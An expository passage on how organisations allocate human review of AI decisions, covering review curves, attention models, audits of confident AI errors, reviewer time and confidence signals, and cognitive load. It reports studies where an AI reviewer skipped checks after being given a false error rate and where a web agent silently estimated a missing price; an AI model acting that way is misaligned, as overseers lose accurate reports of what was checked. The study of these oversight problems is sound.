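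### Review curves and time spent

A review curve shows how much the decisions improve as a person works through a queue. The horizontal axis is the share of cases reviewed, and the vertical axis is either the share of errors removed or the accuracy of all the decisions. If the cases are reviewed in random order, the curve is a straight line. A good order makes it rise steeply at first and then flatten. Evaluators can summarise the curve by the area under it or by the share of cases a person must review to reach a target.

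*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) plots such curves for two collections of English sentences with translations into formal logic, which researchers use to test AI models. Experts had found about 42% of the translations in each collection to be wrong. An AI model checked every translation and proposed a correction for any it flagged as wrong or uncertain, and a simulated reviewer went through the doubtful cases first. In the first collection, accuracy reached 90% after the reviewer had seen about 20% of the cases. Reaching the same accuracy by reviewing the original translations in random order would have required seeing 76% of them.

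The order explains only part of that difference. A person who reviews 20% of the cases can raise accuracy by at most 20 points, so the AI's own corrections must have raised it from 57.5% to at least 70% before any human review. In the second collection, reviewing 5% of the cases was enough, so the AI's corrections must have produced most of the gain there. The simulated reviewer also never made a mistake. A real one would make some, which would flatten the curve.

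A curve that counts errors can make the wrong plan look better when some errors matter more than others. In the example of 1,000 cases, ranking by chance of error removes 10 errors in 200 minutes, while the best plan removes only about 5 but prevents 50% more loss. The vertical axis should therefore show loss, and the horizontal axis should show minutes if some cases take longer than others.

If the review software logs how long each decision stays open, evaluators can also test whether reviewers spend more time where review is more valuable. A simple test is the rank correlation between time and value, which is 1 if sorting the cases by either one gives the same order, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Evaluators should compare cases of similar length, because long documents take longer to read whatever is at stake. Time is only a rough sign of scrutiny, but it is a better sign of attention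 than rejection rates, such as the 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts that Claude Code users reject.

Time should not rise in proportion to value, however. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the chance of not yet having found an error shrinks steadily with time. If finding an error that is present takes s minutes on average and repairing it costs R, the best time to spend is

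s × ln[e × (M − R) / s],

or nothing if that is negative. Suppose s is 5 minutes, R is 10 and an error that gets through costs 600. A draft with a 10% chance of error then deserves about 12 minutes, and one with a 20% chance deserves about 16. Doubling the risk adds only three and a half minutes, because the first minutes of a search find the most. Below an error chance of 0.85%, checking isn't worth the time at all. A reviewer who spends only slightly longer on much riskier cases may therefore be doing the right thing, which is a reason to use a rank correlation instead of fitting a straight line.

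### What draws attention away from important cases

Few reviewers calculate the value of review, and research on pilots suggests what guides them instead. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and others developed a model of where people look, known as SEEV after its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, express the chance of looking at a given area as

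P = s × S − ef × EF + ex × EX + v × V.

The capital letters describe the display or the surroundings, and the small letters are weights for how strongly each property affects the person. Salience (S) is how much an event catches the eye, rated from 1 (a change without extra brightness) to 4 (repeated flashing). Effort (EF) is the work of moving attention to the event, calculated from how far the person has to turn. Expectancy (EX) is how often something changes there.

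Value (V) is the importance of the tasks that the area supports. In the researchers' example, avoiding a collision has a weight of 0.8 and keeping the right speed and heading 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The main flight display is relevant only to the second task and has a value of 0.08.

Expectancy and value describe where a person ought to look, while salience and effort describe what draws them elsewhere, although avoiding effort can be sensible because getting to the evidence takes time. Wickens and Sebok report that the model predicted how pilots in a realistic Boeing 747 simulator distributed their attention, with a correlation of 0.85. Wickens and colleagues compared a version of the model with the 25 flight-simulator studies of unexpected events, and its predicted miss rates were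 within 14 percentage points of the observed rates in all six conditions.

Nobody in those studies was reviewing an AI's decisions, but we can use the model to predict some likely mistakes. A red warning about formatting will draw attention away from an unmarked payment. Reviewers will consult evidence less if it is in another program, however much it matters. Because expectancy depends on how often things change, they will also give more attention to a busy log of harmless actions than to a quiet one where the rare entry could be a deleted database. That last mistake may be the most harmful, because in the example of 1,000 cases, two thirds of the best plan's benefit comes from reviewing decisions that are wrong only 2% of the time.

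Overloaded people also have to decide when to leave one task for another. *Discrete task switching in overload* (Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria, 2015) combined 31 experiments on this choice. People stayed with their current task about 60% of the time and preferred an easier task to a harder one about 63% of the time. Priority had a weaker influence, although only three studies tested it. In one of them, priority affected how long pilots stayed on a task but did not clearly affect whether they switched to it. In experiments from the researchers' own laboratory, participants favored an easy, conspicuous task over one they rated as more interesting and more important.

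A reviewer with a long queue may likewise clear the easy cases first. In the example, spending 200 minutes on routine cases would prevent one unit of loss, an efficiency of 0.07, much worse than choosing at random. The percentages from the experiments probably don't apply to reviewers, because most of the tasks were simple and people could switch every second or so. Still, an organisation can easily guard against this by sorting the queue by value per minute, showing the evidence beside the decision and keeping bright warnings for cases where a mistake would cause a large loss.

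### Whether review would change the decision

To sort a queue this way, an organisation has to predict what a reviewer would contribute to each case. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) argue that knowledge the reviewer has and the AI lacks helps only if it would change what happens to the patient or applicant. They criticise the usual approach for asking only whether the reviewer has such knowledge. They propose a score called boundary regret, which is the expected loss from sticking with the AI's choice after hearing what the reviewer knows. They prove that this score equals the value of consulting the reviewer if everyone updates their beliefs correctly.

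Suppose treating a sick patient is worth 5 units, leaving a healthy one alone is worth 1, and mistakes are worth nothing. Treatment is the better choice whenever the chance of disease is above one in six. The AI estimates one patient's chance of disease at 50%, and a radiologist's reading would move it to either 30% or 70%. Both are above one in six, so the patient would be treated either way, and the reading adds nothing even though the AI is about as uncertain as it can be.

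For another patient, the AI's estimate is 20%, and the radiologist's reading would move it to 8% or 32% with equal probability. At 8%, treatment is no longer worthwhile. Among 100 such patients, the radiologist would call off treatment for 50, of whom 46 are healthy and 4 are sick. The gain is 46 × 1 − 4 × 5 = 26 units, or 0.26 per patient. The formula for the value of review gives the same answer, with the 4 sick patients counted as false overrides. A reviewer with time for only one of the two cases should take the second, but ranking by the AI's uncertainty would put the first ahead.

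The researchers tested the boundary regret score on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had read for five conditions. They judged each radiologist against the majority view of the other four. When there was time to review 10% of the cases and both kinds of mistake counted equally, ranking cases by boundary regret achieved 88% of the gain possible for someone who already knew the answers. Ranking by the AI's uncertainty achieved 74%, and random choice 39%. Ranking by how much the radiologist would improve the prediction achieved only 46%, which supports the argument that how much a radiologist knows about a case differs from how useful their review is.

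When a missed disease counted as five times as bad as a false alarm, reviewing the cases closest to the treatment threshold achieved 97% of the possible gain, compared with nearly 100% for boundary regret. This rule is much simpler, so an organisation that knows its threshold could start with it. When false alarms counted as the worse mistake, review had almost no benefit however the researchers chose the cases, because it hardly ever changed the decision.

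These results come from a statistical formula that combined the AI's estimate with the radiologist's reading. Real doctors may weigh the two differently. The score also depends on accurate probabilities. In one simulation, the researchers distorted the AI's odds by a factor of about 2.7, and the score then indicated that review had value in about half of the cases where it had none.

### Sending people to parts of a task

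Some decisions consist of many smaller judgements, and a person may need to make only a few of them. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Should Humans Step In?*, using 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. They divided reviewing into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and whether the evidence supports the claims, and had an AI model score all ten. They asked which aspects also needed a person's judgement to predict the average score given by the paper's reviewers.

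The rule prioritises aspects that affect the overall score and for which the AI's rating leaves much of the human judgement unexplained. It always selected the same three: the evidence for the claims, originality and significance. Predictions based on human judgements of these three aspects and the AI's ratings of all ten were about as accurate as predictions based on human judgements of all ten without AI. The average error was at most 0.013 points higher on the ten-point scale.

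Sending people to the aspects where disagreement between the AI and humans was likely to be largest worked worse. If an AI rates every paper two points too high, the disagreement is large, but subtracting two points fixes it without human help. A person is more useful where the AI gives nearly every paper the same rating but human opinions vary. Ranking aspects by importance alone also did badly, and was significantly worse than choosing them at random in most comparisons.

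The study used old reviews, and another AI model extracted the human judgements from them, so no reviewer actually worked this way. Tan and colleagues do not claim that the method saves hours, since someone who judges three aspects still has to read the paper. Matching past scores is also a doubtful goal if past reviewers overlooked something. The rule never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed it, so the data contained no evidence that a person's view of it would matter. The researchers recommend that organisations decide in advance which aspects a person must always judge. Always having a person judge ethics required one extra human judgement per paper and hardly changed the accuracy of the predictions.

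### AI reviewers with a false error rate

Reviewers can also misallocate effort because someone has misinformed them about the AI. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers, so the results aren't direct evidence about people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings, and could look up any figure in the source. Lijo had planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. Under the model's instructions, each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error lost 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

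When the instructions gave the true error rate, the AI reviewer followed this arithmetic closely. At a rate of 2%, it looked up nothing in three quarters of its reviews, and at 10% and above it looked up all nine figures every time. It very rarely looked up only some of the figures, although a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

Lijo then told the AI reviewer that 3% of briefs contained an error, when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it was told the true rate. Adding an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing. Whenever it looked up the relevant line, it corrected the error, so it missed errors only because it didn't look.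 A catch rate alone would not have revealed that cause.

People might respond less sharply to a stated error rate, or might ignore it. But many companies already use one AI to check another, and they should take the error rate in the instructions from recent audits.

### Errors the AI does not flag

If reviewers use the AI's own flags or confidence to choose which cases to check, they will miss those where the AI is wrong but highly confident, because these go to the bottom of the queue. Brunello and colleagues found that about half of the translations passed the AI's check and that more than 97% of those were right. Even at that accuracy, about four errors in the first collection could remain among cases that a busy team would never open.

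The problem is worse when the errors leave no trace in what the AI can read. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated different ways of reviewing applications for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. From October 2027, states whose rate of incorrect payments reaches 6% will have to cover part of the cost of the benefits. An AI that reads the case file could notice that a caseworker had mistyped the wages on a payslip, but not that the applicant had income from a job they never mentioned.

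Chohlas-Wood compared reviewing the cases the AI flagged with reviewing cases chosen by a risk score. The score uses household size, income and similar facts to predict which cases are likely to contain an error.

Twenty-six states and the District of Columbia were at or above the error-rate threshold. Checking only the cases the AI flagged brought 19 of these 27 jurisdictions below it, and checking cases in order of risk score alone brought 25 below it. Checking the flagged cases first and then the unflagged ones in order of risk worked for all 26 states but not for the District of Columbia. Reviewers in California reached the target quickly using only the flags, while those in Massachusetts ran out of flagged cases when the error rate was still too high.

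In the typical jurisdiction, using the risk score alone also took about seven times as much review time as the combination. That ratio depends heavily on Chohlas-Wood's assumptions that checking a flag takes 5 minutes and fixes a real error 80% of the time, while an ordinary check of one part of a case takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time. The AI was simulated and read no case files. When it could detect fewer kinds of error, its flags alone were enough in only 14 of the 27 jurisdictions, and when it could also detect unreported information, they were enough in all 27.

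The simulation was possible only because states already audit a random sample of households every month. Auditors re-examine the files, interview the people again and collect new information. Those audits show how much income goes unreported, and the risk model was trained on them to predict where errors tend to occur. A state that checked only flagged cases would have no record of the errors its AI missed, and might conclude that the AI was finding nearly every error.

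Random audits of unflagged cases are therefore the best way to address confident errors, and Tan and colleagues recommend them for the same reason. They need not reduce allocation efficiency much. If the reviewer with 200 minutes spends 20 of them auditing five routine cases thoroughly, ten error-prone cases go unchecked and allocation efficiency drops from 1 to about 0.94. With such a batch every day, the reviewer would audit 15 routine cases in three days. If the AI is in fact wrong in 20% of routine cases instead of 1%, those 15 audits have a 96% chance of finding at least one error. At that error rate, a minute spent checking routine cases would be as valuable as a minute spent on high-stakes ones.

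Smaller problems take longer to find. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, the reviewer would need about 300 audits with no errors, which would take 60 days. Random audits are also likely to miss very rare disasters, so an organisation should audit a larger share of the cases where an error would be expensive. It must then correct for this when it estimates the overall error rate. If it audits one in 100 small payments, each error it finds there represents about 100 errors among all small payments. The auditor also needs evidence that the AI did not have, such as the state auditors' new interviews.

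Audit results can guide later audits. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, studied companies that use AI to predict the answers to many questions, such as how customers will respond to a survey, and collect some human answers to correct the predictions. If a company knew how hard each question was for the AI, the ideal number of human answers would be proportional to

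√(w × A / c),

where w is the importance of the question, A is the variation in human answers that the AI's prediction leaves unexplained, and c is the cost of one human answer. A question with four times as much unexplained variation gets only twice as many answers, because each further answer to the same question adds less than the one before. An organisation could use this rule to estimate error rates for different types of case. A type with a 10% error rate would get about three times as many audits as an equally important one with a 1% error rate.

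A is unknown at the start, so the method estimates it as human answers come in. Each answer improves the estimate for its question and shows how reliable the AI is on it. The method gives extra weight to questions with little information so far, so a question still gets attention even if its first few answers looked good. In a simulation with 2,000 human answers, the method's expected error was 3.4% above the lowest possible, compared with 36.4% when every question got the same number of answers.

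The benefit was much smaller in a real survey with 68 questions, where the method matched the accuracy of equal allocation with at most 4.5% fewer human answers. When the researchers adjusted the survey so that the questions varied widely in importance, cost and difficulty, the method reduced errors by up to 40%. An organisation whose decisions are similar in these respects can therefore spread its audits evenly and lose little accuracy.

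## Reading time, gaze and confidence as evidence of careful checking

Audits and planted errors test only a sample of reviews. Review software can log how long every case stayed open, what the reviewer typed and sometimes where they looked. If these signals showed whether a reviewer had examined what mattered, an organisation could stop a careless approval before it took effect.

Dissanayake and colleagues tested many of these signals together in an experiment with 36 programmers. They distinguish three dimensions of oversight. Perceived oversight is people's own view of how carefully and successfully they evaluated the AI's work, which the researchers measured by asking them to rate their confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5. Behavioural oversight is what people visibly do to find evidence beyond the AI's first output, such as reading the code, rereading the requirements or running tests.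 Effective oversight is whether their evaluation identified and fixed a defect the researchers had planted.

### An agent that was right, silently wrong or visibly wrong

Each participant completed six short programming tasks in Python. They asked a coding agent to write a function, and its code went straight into their file. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could submit it. Participants were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

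The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. For example, one program had to total members' bills and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not.

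Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable result. The catch rate rose between the first round of three tasks and the second. The 43 misses include four defects that participants recognised but failed to fix. Catch rates for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

| Average for tasks with a silent defect | Caught | Missed |
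|---|---|---|
| Confidence, first round (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Confidence, second round (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| Thoroughness (1 to 5) | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Minutes on the task | 10.8 | 5.8 |
| Share of time without typing | 62.2% | 42.5% |
| Eye fixations per minute | 147 | 167 |

Confidence gave little warning of misses. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 misses (79%), so a rule that sent work for a second review only when confidence was below 4 would not have caught any of those 34.

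Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found the same problem among 86 programmers who judged assertions, which are statements in code of what a program's result must satisfy. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6, close to Reviewer B's. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Comments that left out part of what an assertion required made them more confident than no comment did, but no more accurate.

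Time spent and pauses in typing distinguished the two groups much better. Multiplying the averages in the table suggests that participants spent about 6.7 minutes not typing when they caught a defect and 2.5 minutes when they missed it. Their typing time differed much less, at roughly 4.1 and 3.3 minutes. Typing speed, the amount deleted and the distance the cursor moved did not distinguish the groups. The pauses are consistent with reading and thinking, although participants may have spent some of them waiting for the agent to revise its code. Software that treats an idle keyboard as a sign of inattention could therefore penalise the more careful reviewers.

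Gaze did not reliably indicate whether participants had caught a silent defect. Across the tasks with silent defects, participants who caught the defect moved their eyes less often and in smaller jumps. But the 16 participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other fixed their eyes on more points per minute during the task where they caught it, the reverse of the overall pattern. Heart and breathing measures did not distinguish caught defects from missed ones.

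These gaze measures describe how people's eyes moved, not whether they looked at the faulty line. Where people look may be more informative. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study by Chandrika and colleagues in which programmers who looked longer at faulty code tended to find more bugs. But an evaluator has to know where the fault is to use that signal.

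### Comparing reviewers with themselves

Ratings of thoroughness were better evidence of careful checking than ratings of confidence, but only when comparing the same person's ratings across tasks. Participants tended to rate themselves as more thorough on tasks where they spent longer, or ran the code more often, than they usually did. But participants who generally gave high ratings did not spend more time or run the code more often than those who gave low ones.

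People use rating scales differently, so one person's 3 may describe the same work as another's 5. They also differ in reading speed and skill. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, yet the less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. Comparing people with themselves removes most of these differences. If Reviewer D usually spends four minutes on a case and Reviewer E usually spends ten, a seven-minute review is unusually long for D and unusually short for E, which a single threshold would hide.

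The 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. Ten rated themselves higher on that task, and only one rated themselves lower. But they gave these ratings afterwards, when those who had fixed a defect knew that their checking had worked. The ratings may partly reflect that success, and if so, they would be a poorer guide for someone who has found nothing and is deciding whether to look again. How long people took, relative to their own average, accounted for only about 7% of the variation in their ratings.

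An organisation that wants to use such comparisons needs a history for each reviewer on cases of similar length and difficulty.

### Does time find errors, or do errors take time?

The difference between 10.8 and 5.8 minutes is a weaker argument for slower reviews than it looks, because Dissanayake and colleagues counted a defect as caught only when the participant had fixed it. The 10.8 minutes include the time spent correcting the code or explaining the problem to the agent, and usually testing the result, so they don't show how long people looked before they noticed a defect.

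The tasks that took longest did not have the highest catch rates. Participants spent an average of 6.1 minutes on the billing task and caught 75% of its defects. They spent an average of 8.7 minutes on a task about overlapping class times and caught 8%. Difficulty probably explains some of this, because a hard task can take longer and its defects can be harder to spot.

Participants in Kaufman and Murali's experiment, which involved no repairs, took an average of 123 seconds to correctly reject a wrong assertion and 97 seconds to accept one. Rejection took 27% longer, compared with 86% longer in the study that included repairs. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but repair work could explain much of the larger gap.

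Even the extra 26 seconds may partly be time programmers spent confirming doubts they already had. In a follow-up study, ten other programmers thought aloud as they worked. They judged an assertion to be wrong in 29 cases and worked through a counterexample in 18 of them. In 14 of those 18, they did so to confirm a judgement they had already formed.

To find out whether more time helps, researchers have to vary how much of it people have. In one experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants who reported high trust in an AI had to wait ten seconds between seeing its recommendation and making their final decision. The delay reduced over-reliance. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that 28 participants in a pathology experiment gave an AI's advice more weight under time pressure, with the average weight rising from 0.48 to 0.54. This greater dependence on the AI does harm only where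 the advice is wrong. Together, the two experiments suggest that time pressure makes people rely more on AI and that even a short delay can reduce over-reliance.

But people can also slow down without checking any better. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) asked 52 people to diagnose an invented disease in pictures of imaginary creatures, with help from an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. Johnson randomly assigned each participant to low stakes (a mild disease and a £1.50 bonus) or high stakes (a life-threatening disease and a £4.50 bonus). The high-stakes group took longer to decide and accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses.

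In the low-stakes group, people who spent longer on a case were more likely to keep a right answer when the AI contradicted it. They were also less likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right, so spending longer was associated more with self-reliance than with good judgement. In the high-stakes group, the link between time and keeping a right answer disappeared. Johnson suggests that the pictures left people unsure of their own judgement and that, under pressure, they deferred to the AI. If so, more time may do little for reviewers unless they have some way to settle their doubts.

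People may also take longer because of how an organisation presents the work. Khojah and colleagues showed 32 software practitioners human-written code with parts labelled as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for a complex passage, and many said they had reviewed it more thoroughly. However, the label did not change how far their eyes jumped as they read, which the researchers take as a sign that they read the code in no more detail. The label also contained the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used the prompt in their review, so they probably spent some of the extra time comparing it with the code. The researchers did not measure how many faults participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time improved the review.

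### Alertness after a visible failure

People can also review more carefully because they have just seen the agent fail. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a task the agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between.

This fits reports from some participants that a visible failure made them suspicious. A success may then have reassured them. But the 11 tasks came from only six people. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 31% to 69% for the first group and 2% to 38% for the second, and even these are too narrow because most people contributed two tasks. The two groups also had different mixes of tasks. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call the evidence suggestive.

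If the effect is real, reviewers who are shown a recent mistake by the AI will check the next case more carefully, and their manager might wrongly conclude that the lesson has lasted. Evaluators should therefore record where each planted error falls relative to the last visible failure, because averaging over the whole session could hide the pattern. Participants fixed 39% of silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one.

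### When an agent's record looks reasonable

Reviewers of AI agents often have a record of the agent's steps as well as its final answer. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues studied how people use such records to find errors in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). They ran three studies of people reviewing an agent that browses the web to answer questions. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

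In the first study, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. It often could not find the youth ticket price, so it estimated one. Of the six participants whose agent did this, only three noticed, and none of those three reached the correct answer.

The second study compared three summaries of an agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different questions, so easier questions may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by how the agent had done the task, although an agent can follow sensible steps on a sensible website and still copy the wrong price. One participant wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable."

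Developers take the same shortcut at work. Dhanorkar interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at one company, and found that many treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. They rarely watched an agent work, and when they did, they mostly glanced at its stated reasoning to see whether that matched what it did.

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new display that linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence for it. Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the small gain came entirely from no longer rejecting two correct answers. Yet when participants missed an error, their confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the old one.

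In that study, participants only had to judge the answer, not repair it, and their review times differed little between hits and misses. With the old display, they took 271 seconds when they recognised a wrong answer and 252 when they accepted it. With the new one, they took 230 and 234. The groups were small, and a suggested limit of five minutes per question probably kept the times close together. Even so, the results give little reason to expect that anyone could have identified the misses from a log of review times.

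*HANSEL* (2026) describes a similar test with 14 people, in which a new display showed the web pages an agent had used and highlighted the relevant passages. Participants who reached the right answer took 130 seconds on average with the new display and 168 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy was 82% with the new display and 75% with the ordinary one, a difference that chance could explain, while confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. Even with the new display, participants submitted a wrong answer about a third of the time when the agent was wrong.

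People who spend less time looking for evidence can finish a review sooner and understand more. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), people answered questions about what coding agents had done and where they had gone wrong. With a new visual display, they were right 95% of the time and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with ordinary logs. The researchers had designed the new display themselves, but the result is still a reason not to judge reviewers who use different tools by the same time standard.

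### Passing tests as proof

Many of the developers Dhanorkar interviewed treated passing tests as proof that the agent's code was correct. One said that reviewing test results is easier than going through the code. Another argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests and the specification, nobody would need to look at the code. That is right if the tests cover everything that matters, and several developers recognised that the shortcut depends on the quality of the tests. But a log that records "all tests passed" doesn't show what the tests left out.

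Dissanayake and colleagues designed the silent defects in their study to pass the checks. One participant said of the tests and checks, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." Another noticed that the supplied example did not test the task's requirement that the program ignore capital letters, tried it, and found that the program failed.

Most participants did more than the required checks, but much of what they did could not have revealed the defect. The researchers followed each of the 71 tasks through the steps that usually led to a catch:

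- In 65 tasks, the participant made some further check, such as asking the agent to look over its own code.
- In 40, the participant checked something specific that the task required.
- In 35, such a check produced evidence that could reveal the defect.
- In 30, the participant recognised the defect from that evidence.
- In 26, the participant then fixed it. Two more defects were fixed in other ways.

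A count of checks would therefore have made nearly everyone look diligent, but what the checks could reveal mattered far more. Participants fixed the defect in 26 of the 35 tasks (74%) where a specific check had produced evidence revealing it, and in 2 of the other 36 (6%). In five tasks, participants failed to recognise the defect even with the evidence on the screen.

This is the best predictor of success in the study, but the researchers could apply it only because they knew what each defect was. An organisation can do the same with planted errors. In ordinary work, the organisation can at least record which tests a reviewer ran and compare them with the list of requirements.

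### What a log can rule out

A very short review can show that someone did not read carefully. Suppose a reviewer approves a 1,200-word report after 20 seconds. Even at 400 words a minute, reading the report would take three minutes, so the reviewer cannot have read it all. Kaufman and Murali similarly discarded 18 of 737 responses as implausibly rushed because each took less than 20 seconds.

Before drawing that conclusion, an organisation has to make sure that the reviewer didn't read the report earlier or in another program, and that the decision required reading all of it. It can set the minimum time by timing accurate reviewers on the same kind of case with the same display. The fastest are a better guide than the average, since some people read quickly and well. A minimum based on the ordinary logs in *From Watching to Steering* could have flagged many of the people who did best with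 the new display.

A long review is much harder to interpret. The reviewer may have left the window open during a phone call, read the wrong part or lacked the knowledge to judge what they read. One developer whom Dhanorkar interviewed had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. The developer admitted to being unable to judge Go code, then said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." A log of that review would show that the developer had read all the code, but not that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

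Minimum times also become less useful if reviewers learn that they must meet them, because anyone can wait before clicking. An organisation can avoid this by using the times to estimate how many reviews are too short to be real, without setting them as targets for individuals. It can also log which evidence reviewers open. If a reviewer approved a payment without opening the invoice, they cannot have compared the payment amount with the invoice amount in that review. If they opened it, they may have compared the amounts or only glanced at the page, and planting a wrong amount would help to show which they did.

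## Cognitive load: how it is measured, and whether AI-assisted work causes overload

Cognitive load is the mental demand of a task relative to what the person can sustain. Reviewing the same contract puts less load on an experienced lawyer than on a trainee, and more on either of them after a sleepless night. A reviewer who approves a long report after 20 seconds may be careless, or may be overloaded, with 200 more reports to review by the evening.

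Overload begins when a task demands more than a person can sustain and their decisions get worse. This happens partly because working memory, the information people can keep in mind while they think, is small. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite research that puts its limit at about four chunks of information when people cannot rehearse them. They write that beyond this limit, thinking collapses rather than just slowing down. A reviewer comparing one invoice with one order is unlikely to reach the limit, but one working out how a change in one file affects six others might.

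Underload, the opposite problem, occurs when a task has too little in it to hold a person's attention. The safety driver in Tempe had almost nothing to do until the last seconds. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, warns that overload and underload can affect the same person on the same day and call for almost opposite remedies. A programmer might spend the morning approving harmless commands and the afternoon trying to understand a change to thirty files. Giving the programmer less to do would help in the afternoon but could make it harder to stay alert in the morning.

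Fatigue and lack of time are easy to mistake for overload. Fatigue builds up over hours of work and goes away with rest, so a case that was manageable in the morning can be too much by late afternoon. A reviewer who lacks time may find every case easy but have too many to finish in the day. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), which discusses researchers who work with AI, also separates time from mental capacity. To check a long AI-generated analysis, these researchers have to identify its assumptions, look at the evidence behind it and work out what else would be wrong if it contained a mistake. Extra time may not help someone who cannot keep all of that in mind, although hurrying makes the problem worse.

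### Whether the cases fit into the day

Lack of time is the easiest of these problems to detect. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the condition for proper review as

V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of outputs to review, L is the time each one needs and C is the time the reviewers have.

Suppose a reviewer receives 240 cases a day and needs 2.5 minutes to check each one properly. That comes to 600 minutes, but a seven-hour day has only 420. The reviewer can check 168 cases properly and leave 72 unchecked, or spend 1.75 minutes on each case.

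An AI then takes over the easy cases and leaves 48 that need 10 minutes each. The reviewer has 80% fewer cases but still needs 480 minutes, an hour more than the day allows. If the hard cases always took 10 minutes, the 192 easy ones took about 38 seconds each, so the AI removed only one fifth of the review time.

The remaining work may also be harder to sustain. Easy cases used to take up a fifth of the reviewer's time and may have offered relief between hard ones. *Flow-by-Flow* notes that fatigue or overload can reduce people's usable time, so C may be shorter than the working day. If this reviewer can do difficult work well for only five hours a day, the limit is 30 cases a day instead of 42.

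An organisation that exceeds the limit may see fewer reported errors and conclude that the AI has improved. Suppose 5% of the 240 cases contain an AI error, which makes 12 errors a day. If reviewers with enough time catch 60% of them, they catch 7.2 on an average day and miss 4.8. If hurry lowers the catch rate to 40%, they catch 4.8 and miss 7.2. Managers who see only the errors that reviewers report would see a third fewer, although the AI still makes 12 a day.

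*Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence on time pressure from patent offices, which give examiners fewer hours per application after certain promotions. Promoted examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. Promotion may also change an examiner's work in other ways, but the pattern is what one would expect if examiners were short of time and found it quicker to approve.

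### The NASA Task Load Index

Researchers usually measure how demanding work is by asking the people who did it, because time records cannot show this. The standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), dates from 1988. After a task, people rate its mental, physical and temporal demand (time pressure), as well as their own performance, effort and frustration. The performance scale runs from success to failure, so a higher rating means a heavier load on all six scales. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), each scale has 21 points and the score is the mean of the six ratings.

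Suppose one reviewer rates a day of checking long contracts and another a day of approving routine requests:

| Scale (1 to 21) | Long contracts | Routine approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 18 | 5 |
| Physical demand | 2 | 4 |
| Temporal demand | 17 | 12 |
| Performance | 8 | 14 |
| Effort | 16 | 12 |
| Frustration | 5 | 19 |
| Mean | 11 | 11 |

Both sets of ratings add up to 66, so both mean scores are 11. But the contract reviewer has hard work and little time without being very frustrated, while the other is bored, annoyed and unsure whether they are doing any good. Evaluators should therefore report the six ratings as well as the mean. Physical demand is low in nearly all desk work, which pulls the mean down.

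The questionnaire works best for comparing two versions of a task. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, people moved a group of robots either by direct remote control or through a helper robot that herded the others. The average score was 11.87 with direct control and 9.66 with the helper, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

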